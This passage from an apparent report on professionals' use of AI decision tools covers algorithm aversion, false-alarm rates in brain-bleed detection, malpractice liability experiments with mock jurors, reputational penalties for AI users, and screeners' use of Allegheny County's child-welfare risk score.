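These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. Even for the decisions most favourable to AI, the analysis predicts that 80% of new studies would have results between −0.26 and +0.66, so some would find aversion to AI.

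The analysis includes no studies from after 2022, so it provides little evidence about how people react to today's language models. Many of its studies asked people to react as patients, job applicants or customers. A patient may want a doctor who sees her as an individual, while a doctor deciding whether to consult a tool may care more about avoiding a missed diagnosis.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from consumer studies with 76,142 participants and found mild aversion to AI on average (−0.21). They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

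The limited evidence on language models suggests that people are not generally averse to their advice. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people preferred a model's advice on ethical dilemmas to a human expert's about 60% of the time. However, a pilot study on dilemmas is weak evidence about professionals working on real cases.

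People can also be averse to an algorithm's advice without deciding differently. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often. A deployer that logged only acceptances would have missed this difference.

### Why an accurate tool can seem inaccurate

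The number of errors a professional sees depends on how common the condition is as well as how good the tool is. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 head scans for bleeding in the brain, and 2% of them (the prevalence) show a bleed. The tool's sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the scans with a bleed. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the other scans unflagged.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
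|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No bleed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The tool is right on 949 of the 1,000 scans, or 95%. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, though, or about 27%. A radiologist hardly notices the 931 scans on which the tool correctly raises no alarm, but she has to look into all 49 false alarms, so the tool seems to her to be wrong almost three times out of four.

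The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

If 20% of the scans showed a bleed, 82% of the same tool's alarms would be right. A hospital that tests a tool on a set of scans with many bleeds may therefore find that fewer of its alarms are right in routine use. At 2% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only from 27% to 29%, but a specificity of 99% would raise it to 65%.

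Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national American practice. The radiologists had access to an AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for detecting brain bleeds. 18% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits, including 52% of specialists in brain imaging and 24% of the others. 11% agreed that the tool had shortened their reading time, and 29% would recommend keeping it.

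In their comments, radiologists blamed many false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and on image flaws, such as those caused by a patient moving. In the survey, 32% agreed that the tool correctly identified most bleeds; those who did not agree include respondents who chose "neutral". Del Gaizo and colleagues point to an "accuracy paradox", in which a tool that performs well overall seems inaccurate because most of its alarms are false. The survey recorded opinions and did not test the tool, so it cannot show how far the paradox explains these answers.

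About half of the radiologists (51%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3% when it contradicted them. Some of this may be stubbornness, but a radiologist can also have good reason to doubt an alarm that contradicts her. If the radiologist in the invented example found 17 of the 18 flagged bleeds herself and correctly judged all 49 false alarms to be normal, the alarm would contradict her 50 times and be right once. Looking again at those 50 scans could still be worthwhile if it saved one patient.

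A deployer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, much as Penda reserves its red pop-up for serious concerns. However, the tool will then miss more cases.

### Letting people change the output

People who reject a tool because they know it will sometimes be wrong might be willing to use it if they can correct its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this by asking people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants read that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between the model's forecasts and their own for 20 students.

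Among people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could completely overrule half of the forecasts but not change the rest. Both groups with some control also made smaller errors than the group with none, because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people online, participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its output, but the amount they could adjust it by barely mattered. Of those who could not change the output, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, also 71% among those who could adjust it by up to 5, and 68% among those limited to 2.

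People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a person or an algorithm. When people could adjust another person's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose to use them rose from 21% to 41%. For an algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%, almost the same increase. People seem reluctant to commit fully to any adviser they know can be wrong.

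In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. Again, people were significantly more likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors. They were slightly more likely to choose the model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

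### What adjustment does to accuracy

Letting people adjust a tool's output can increase use but make their final decisions less accurate than the tool alone. In a third experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who adjusted it without limit missed by 20.3, and those who ignored it missed by 24.5.

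People picked their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people offered limited adjustment also did better overall than those offered unlimited adjustment. The relevant comparison for a deployer is with what people would do otherwise. Unlimited adjustment made the model's forecasts worse, but it was still better than having people reject the model altogether.

Adjustments can also help. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Professionals often have such information. For example, a doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a medicine last week, which may not be in the record the model uses.

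A cap on adjustments suits forecasting games better than professional work. A doctor who could move a risk score by only 10 points would be responsible for a decision she did not fully control. The cap would also make her use of the tool less voluntary, because she could not reject its advice.

People who could adjust the model's output by only two percentiles chose the model nearly as often as people who could change it much more. This should also worry anyone who wants use to be voluntary, because a deployer could raise use by giving professionals a feeling of control but little actual control.

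### Adjusting and overriding at work

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online, with people who had no career at stake. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which gave a randomly chosen group of its customer service agents an assistant built on a language model. During a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion as it was, change it or ignore it.

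On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and received better customer ratings. But their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents with low ratings before the experiment gained the most.

When the fifth of agents with the highest earlier ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and with the assistant these top agents spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a way of working that already served these agents well.

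The freedom to edit or ignore the suggestions didn't prevent this. An agent can reject a suggestion she recognizes as bad, but she may not notice that reading suggestions is slowing her down. Ni and colleagues recommend giving top performers feedback on their results so that they can adjust how they work. Customer service agents follow fairly standard procedures and have less at stake in each case than doctors or judges, so the effect may differ in size for those professions. Still, an experienced professional who chooses not to use a tool may be right about how it would affect her work.

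Retail managers also override suggested prices. Ni and colleagues cite a 2023 study of these managers by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca as an example of people putting their own expertise ahead of an algorithm's advice. An override may be a mistake, or the manager may know something the algorithm has no data on, such as a rival shop closing across the street. To find out which, a retailer would have to compare sales after overrides with sales in similar cases where managers kept the suggested price.

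## Liability and reputation: who answers for a decision made with AI

A radiologist who wrongly overrides an AI's warning may leave a patient with brain damage and have to defend her decision in court, whereas a shop manager who wrongly overrides a suggested price loses some sales. Using AI may also hurt a professional's reputation with colleagues and managers, even when nothing goes wrong.

### Four outcomes and the legal risk in each

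Suppose a professional consults an AI tool and gets a clear answer. She can follow or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The decision is right, so there is normally no injury to sue over. | The patient or client may suffer harm and argue that she should have caught the error. |
| She rejects it | The patient or client may suffer harm and use the AI's answer as evidence against her. | She has prevented an error, but perhaps nobody will ever know. |

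Claims usually come from only two of these outcomes, because a person has to suffer harm before suing. A doctor who rejects ten wrong recommendations and one right one may have helped her patients considerably, but only her rejection of the right one is likely to lead to a malpractice claim.

A doctor is not liable just because her decision was wrong. In both the United States and Germany, a patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). A breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and care the law expects of a competent member of the profession.

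*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes a "dual liability exposure", in which a doctor could be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate AI tool that was available.

Other parties may also be liable for the same injury. A doctor can be sued for malpractice over their own conduct, a hospital under vicarious liability for the conduct of its staff, and a manufacturer under product liability for defective software. A patient may be able to bring all three claims, and suing the hospital or the manufacturer does not by itself release the doctor from liability.

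### How wider adoption could change the standard of care

American courts have traditionally defined the standard of care by custom, meaning what other physicians normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Under either test, expert witnesses usually tell the jury about normal practice.

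If courts look to custom, a doctor who works without AI faces little legal risk for it while most of her colleagues do the same. This is still the case for diagnosis in general, since most physicians in the American Medical Association's survey did not use AI for it. If nearly all radiologists came to use software that detects brain bleeds, an expert could testify that a competent radiologist would have run it. The reasonable-physician test could expose doctors to liability sooner, because a jury might think it unreasonable to ignore a cheap and accurate tool even if few doctors had adopted it.

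Wider adoption could also raise the standard for people who do use AI. If most radiologists look at a scan before they see the software's result, one who looks at the result first may have to explain why. A custom of consulting a tool doesn't require following its advice, so a doctor could comply by reading the advice and rejecting it for good reasons.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Few malpractice cases have involved medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,334 US adults considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). The researchers randomly assigned participants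 to five groups and gave each group different information about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed case.

| What participants learned | Share who found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and how often its alarms are false | 48.8% |

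The radiologist's position was much worse when the AI had found the bleed she missed. An AI that missed it too may not have helped her, since with about 270 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

Information about the tool's errors made a large difference. In the previous section's example of 1,000 head scans, 73% of the tool's alarms were false (its false discovery rate) and 0.2% of its all-clears were wrong (its false omission rate). A juror who knows that most alarms are false can understand why a radiologist might doubt one. A deployer that measures these rates on its own patients therefore gives professionals information they need for their work, and perhaps a better defence in court.

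Bernstein calls the harsher judgement an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. A simpler explanation may be that the software's finding showed the bleed was visible enough to find, which a juror could reasonably count against the radiologist. None of the five groups read about a human colleague who had spotted the bleed, so the experiment cannot separate a penalty for ignoring AI from a penalty for ignoring any correct warning.

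In March 2026, Bernstein's team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, testing whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how liable people think she is. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, half read that she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The others read that she looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found nothing either time.

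AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two reads. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 33 percentage points. The 52.9% figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI.

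AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passive deference to the machine. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the story the jurors read, because the radiologist disagreed with the machine in both versions. The jurors may instead have thought she dismissed its warning too quickly.

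Reading each scan twice takes longer, and it didn't help the patient in the story. But a hospital may have reason to adopt the practice whatever jurors think of it, because reading first without the AI produces the independent judgement that a deployer needs to measure reliance. The experiment didn't test whether a double read protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

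The two experiments above concern a doctor who disagrees with a correct AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer also tested what happens when a doctor follows bad advice. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had received an AI system's recommendation for the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

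Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable. Tacconelli and colleagues, whose team includes all three original researchers, repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
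|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The doctor with the lowest rating had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so her rating doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if she had given it against the AI's advice. The difference was the same for the non-standard dose. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised a doctor's rating more than giving the standard dose did, which raised it by 0.68 points.

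In the experiments, rejecting unusual AI advice did not protect the doctor. In 2020, participants rated the doctor who rejected the non-standard dose slightly lower than the one who accepted it. In all three later samples, the two ratings were close enough for the researchers to treat them as equivalent. Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following such advice, because courts favour standard care and rejecting the advice would therefore be safer.

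Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The later US results do not support this. By 2023 the benefit of agreeing with the AI had fallen from 1.22 points to 0.42, although the order of the four ratings was the same. The wording of the question changed between the two experiments, and the researchers excluded about a third of participants from the first analysis and almost half of the US participants from the second, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The fall may therefore not reflect a change in public opinion.

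The German physicians' views are especially relevant because German courts have no lay juries for these cases and rely heavily on independent medical experts whom they appoint. The physicians were more lenient than the public and considered it just as reasonable to accept non-standard advice as standard advice. But the 248 doctors in the sample came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

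### What invented cases can show about courts

Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, these experiments are good evidence that a detail such as an AI's warning can change how people judge a doctor. We can't reliably infer from them how often doctors would lose in court, because real jurors hear from experts on both sides and have to reach a verdict together. In the brain-bleed case, the patient's lawyer would probably challenge the error rates that helped the radiologist in the experiment.

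Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments may still be relevant to these claims, because lawyers negotiating a settlement consider what a jury would probably decide. For example, a hospital's insurer might offer more money if the records show that the radiologist dismissed a correct alert.

All the stories begin with a patient who has already come to harm. A doctor choosing what to do also has to consider how likely harm is:

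risk of liability = chance of harm × chance that she is liable if harm occurs

Suppose a clinician believes that the AI's advice is wrong. She estimates a 20% chance of harm to the patient if she follows it and a 5% chance if she rejects it. If a jury would blame her half the time for harm after following the advice and three-quarters of the time for harm after rejecting it, her overall risk of being blamed is 10% if she follows it and 3.75% if she rejects it. Rejecting the advice is safer for both her and the patient, even though a jury would be more likely to blame her if harm occurred.

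### Defensive compliance and avoidance

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Professionals who use AI can similarly follow a recommendation they doubt because rejecting it would be harder to defend, which might be called defensive compliance. *Explainability matters* (2025), which examines liability rules in healthcare, concludes that following the AI's recommendation appears to be legally safer.

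In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021), Stremitzer recommends that doctors use their best judgement when an AI proposes a non-standard treatment, but accept the proposal when in doubt. He adds that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm. A doctor who followed this recommendation would override the AI only when she was confident, and would stop acting on the milder doubts that often lead people to check again.

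Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests as a result. In the example of 1,000 head scans, a radiologist who deferred to the AI every time it flagged a bleed she did not see would catch one more bleed but report 49 that did not exist. Some of those errors could be serious, because the drug in the brain-bleed story dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. A false report of a bleed could lead doctors to withhold it from a stroke patient who needs it.

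This problem is harder for psychiatrists because they often have no scan to recheck. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment differed from the AI's, for example when a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk. Even if the psychiatrist talks to the patient and decides the risk is low, the warning stays in the record.

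The juror experiments suggest that avoiding an AI tool, so that there are no warnings to ignore, is often a poor way for a professional to protect herself from liability. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss four bleeds, and all four patients would sue. With a 56% chance of losing each case, she could expect to lose 2.2 of them. Now suppose she uses a tool that flags three of the four bleeds. If she accepts two warnings and rejects one, she misses two bleeds, the one whose warning she rejected and the one the tool didn't flag, and could expect to lose 1.2 cases. If she rejects all three warnings, she could expect to lose 2.7. In this example, the tool increases her legal risk only in that last case.

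Avoiding AI may make more sense when the main risk of the work is relying on AI too much. A lawyer who files a document citing invented cases makes an error that the judge and the other side can find in minutes, but nobody is likely to sue her for researching more slowly without AI. In *When Risk Becomes Professional*, Khan and Schwarz (2026) propose to test whether accountability to regulators makes finance staff more likely to avoid AI they consider risky, but they have not yet reported results.

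*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* recommends that hospitals adopt protocols to shield clinicians who override a flawed AI recommendation. Such a protocol would mainly protect clinicians who seldom need it, because correctly rejecting bad advice seldom harms anyone. A clinician needs more protection when she overrides a recommendation carefully but turns out to be wrong. The hospital can promise not to discipline her and to pay for her defence, but its protocol does not bind the patient or the court.

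### Why an indemnity does not remove the duty

Some vendors offer an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover certain losses if their product causes a legal claim. Usually only the organisation that bought the tool can enforce this promise, which may have limits and conditions. An indemnity can change who pays, but it doesn't change the professional's duty to the patient, client or court, none of whom signed the contract.

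Responsibility is especially clear for lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that an AI tool has no legal agency and that the lawyer who signs and submits a filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool wrote the draft. If the filing cites cases that do not exist, a vendor might reimburse the firm for a fine, but it cannot accept a disciplinary penalty for the lawyer or restore the judge's trust in her.

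*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* also argues that lawyers can no longer claim to be surprised by invented citations. If a model's design and the material it receives make these errors predictable, they are a foreseeable risk that a competent lawyer should guard against. The same reasoning could count against vendors, who know far more about the design, but courts have not settled how product liability applies to legal research tools. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court allowed claims over the design of a different kind of algorithm to go forward, but a decision at that stage doesn't establish that the company is liable.

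### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Accountability means that a person may have to explain her conduct to somebody who can reward or punish her. She may answer for whether the decision turned out well (outcome accountability) or for how she reached it (process accountability), such as whether she examined the evidence, considered the AI's known weaknesses and had a reason for her choice. The two can lead to different judgments. In the second *Nature Health* experiment, the outcome was equally bad for both radiologists, but far fewer people found fault with the one who had read the scan twice.

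In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on judgement under accountability, Sluga asks whether scrutinising a person's process leads to more accurate decisions than scrutinising only the outcome. Professionals' use of AI gives a good reason to look at the process. A doctor who accepts everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time will usually have good outcomes, and someone who looked only at outcomes might not notice for months that she had stopped checking.

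Researchers have also tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, with mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with the help of an automated aid. Students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier flight-simulation study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced automation bias.

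The effect was harder to produce with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots on simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots also know that lives depend on them, so an experimenter may be unable to add much to their sense of responsibility.

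Many deployers tell their staff that they are responsible for decisions made with AI, and Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of this message. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made mistakes. Some received only general information about the dashboard, some were also told that it could make errors, and others were told that they were responsible for the decision. People who were told about possible errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but people who were reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants.

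A policy that says "the clinician remains responsible" may settle who gets the blame without making anyone more careful. It doesn't show clinicians what to look for, and it doesn't mean that anyone will ask them to explain a particular decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task and the interface as well as with accountability. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort.

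Software often requires doctors to give a written reason when they override an AI recommendation, but not when they accept one. Accepting then takes one click, while overriding takes a minute and leaves a statement that a lawyer may later quote. If a hospital wants to hold doctors accountable for how they reach decisions, it could ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides. Even then, doctors may learn to write convincing reasons without checking the recommendations any more carefully.

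### What colleagues and managers think of AI users

Liability matters only in the rare case that leads to a claim, but professionals may worry about their reputation every day. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. In the three versions of the case, the physician did not use generative AI, used it as her main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify her own decision. The clinicians rated her skill and competence out of 7 and the patient's overall healthcare experience out of 5.

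| The physician's use of AI | Clinical skill | Competence | Healthcare experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify her decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As her main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Clinicians thought less of a colleague who let AI lead her decision. They also took almost a full point off her skill rating when she used it only to check a decision she had already made, which is the cautious use that many deployers recommend. Yet the same clinicians considered generative AI moderately useful for making accurate assessments, rating it 4.30 out of 7 on average.

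Only about 7% of the clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey. It ran in August and September 2024, when fewer American physicians used AI than do now, and colleagues may have become more tolerant since. Participants also judged a stranger they knew very little about. Clinicians who have worked with someone for years have better evidence of her skill.

Fear of such judgements can make people reject good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". For each image, workers chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would then score them, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay.

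In one group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. In another, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what she would see, and also that her instructions were to judge who would be most accurate if they did the same AI-assisted task again. Almog describes a worker's choice with a simple rule. She switches to the AI's answer if

p ≤ κ − λ

where p is her confidence in her own answer, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty she expects for being seen to rely on it. If nobody can see, λ is zero, and a worker who is 80% sure should switch to an AI that is right 85% of the time. If she expects a penalty worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, she switches only when she is no more than 75% sure. She therefore keeps her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

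The results fit this account. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Final accuracy was also lower when reliance was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so fear for their reputation explains only part of their under-reliance.

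A third group learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but they relied on the AI no more than the other workers whose reliance was visible. Workers could also choose a strength to highlight in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they used AI.

Workers were right to expect a penalty for relying on AI, at least from one another. Almog rehired some of them to score other workers. Giving someone a high score made the scorer more likely to be paired with that person, whose later accuracy determined the scorer's pay. Scorers still deducted slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. Doubts about the quality of AI-assisted work cannot easily explain this, because the scorers could see each worker's accuracy.

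Sorting images for $10 is very different from treating patients, but the same concern could be stronger in professions where people take pride in their judgement. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people accepted less advice from an AI when others could see it, even though the others' opinion didn't affect their pay. The effect was larger among participants from ethnic minorities than among white participants. A deployer that shows managers how often each person changes her mind after seeing the AI's answer may therefore make decisions worse, and may affect some groups of staff more than others.

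Managers also penalise the use of AI. In a 2026 study in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that supervisors trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. They did not base this difference in trust on the quality of the work.

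Some of this distrust may be reasonable. A supervisor who cannot check a report, and who knows that language models invent facts, has reason to be more careful if an AI helped write it. But that would justify checking the report more closely, and doesn't mean the employee is less trustworthy.

An employer's policy can reduce the penalty. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science news site *Hayadan*, reports that supervisors still trusted AI users less when the organisation permitted AI. When the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared. Tangermann, by contrast, writes that the penalty exists even in workplaces that encourage AI.

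### Concealed use

A professional who finds AI useful but expects people to think less of her for using it can use it without telling them. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which people lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. This may help explain why some of the clinicians interviewed for *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* hid their use of it.

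People also use AI without approval for other reasons. The American Management Association's *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* reports that unsanctioned use has grown, even though employees trust their leaders more on AI, because employees are moving faster than their organisations. A doctor who opens ChatGPT because her hospital has no approved chatbot may be quite willing to talk about it. A deployer needs to know whether people lack an approved tool or want to hide their AI use, because providing a tool would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

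When professionals hide their use of AI, it is harder for a deployer to learn about errors. Suppose 20 caseworkers privately use the same chatbot to summarise files, and it often leaves out the deadline for an appeal. Those who notice correct their own summaries and tell nobody, because warning colleagues would reveal how they work. Their manager may find out only when a family misses its deadline. Meanwhile, the organisation concludes from its usage figures that caseworkers have no interest in AI, so it offers no training and doesn't look for a safer tool. The caseworkers may also have sent families' personal details to a company that has no agreement with the organisation.

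Hiding the use of AI also hurts the professional. The jurors' reaction to the double read suggests that, if a decision goes wrong, it helps to show how carefully she made it. A doctor who hid her use of a chatbot has no record of having checked its answer. If the other side discovers the conversation, she will have to explain why she hid it as well as defend the decision.

A rule requiring everyone to disclose their use of AI won't solve this problem if disclosure still damages their reputation, because the people with the most to lose will have the strongest reason to break it. The experiments suggest that a deployer can reduce that damage by openly encouraging AI use and presenting it as a way to check one's own decision. A hospital could also record AI use automatically for everyone who has the tool, so that a note in the file no longer makes one doctor seem less sure of herself than her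 colleagues. It would have to keep those records from whoever decides on promotions, or doctors might go back to using AI on their own phones.

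## Officials who are required to see a risk score

Some officials cannot choose whether to consult an AI tool, because their agency shows them its output in every eligible case. Screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Pittsburgh see a risk score before they decide whether to send an investigator, and many American judges receive one before they set bail or pass sentence. A risk score ranks a person or family by how likely some bad outcome is, such as a new arrest. The official still makes the decision, so these settings show how much a deployer gains by requiring officials to see the score.

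Most of the tools used in courts are far simpler than a language model. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that almost all of them are weighted checklists, which add up points for a defendant's age, criminal record and other characteristics. Courts in 28 states used them at sentencing, as did some counties in at least seven other states.

### From county records to a score

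Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener can screen the report in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. The county must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Screeners have discretion only over less specific reports that a child is at risk, and the tool is meant for those reports.

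The screener listens to the caller and can look up the family in the county's databases, which contain hundreds of items. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool's first version condensed them. One statistical model estimated each child's chance of being removed from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used demographic details and records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone involved. The software converted each estimate to a rank from 1 to 20, then showed the screener the highest rank that either model had given any child in the report.

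Suppose a report concerns two siblings. The removal model ranks them 9 and 14, and the repeat-report model ranks them 12 and 19, so the screener sees the highest of the four ranks, 19, as the score. A report carried a "mandatory screen-in" label if any child's removal rank was 18 or more. This report would not have carried the label, because its highest removal rank is 14.

A screener could screen out a labelled report only with her supervisor's approval, so the label did not compel an investigation, despite its name. She could go against any other score without approval.

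### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

The tool changed which families the county investigated, but not how many. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screeners' decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 with those from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out reports on which screeners had no discretion. Screeners sent investigators in about 45% of cases in both periods, probably because the county investigated as many families as its staff could handle. In the second period, they sent investigators to more of the families at highest risk and fewer of those at low or moderate risk. They sent investigators for 71% of the reports that met the threshold for the mandatory label, up from 58% in the first period.

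Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some items, so a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most of the scores shown were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one the screener saw.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If screeners had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct. After these investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose correct score was higher and only 15% of the others. The screeners had evidently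 found signs of risk that the displayed score missed.

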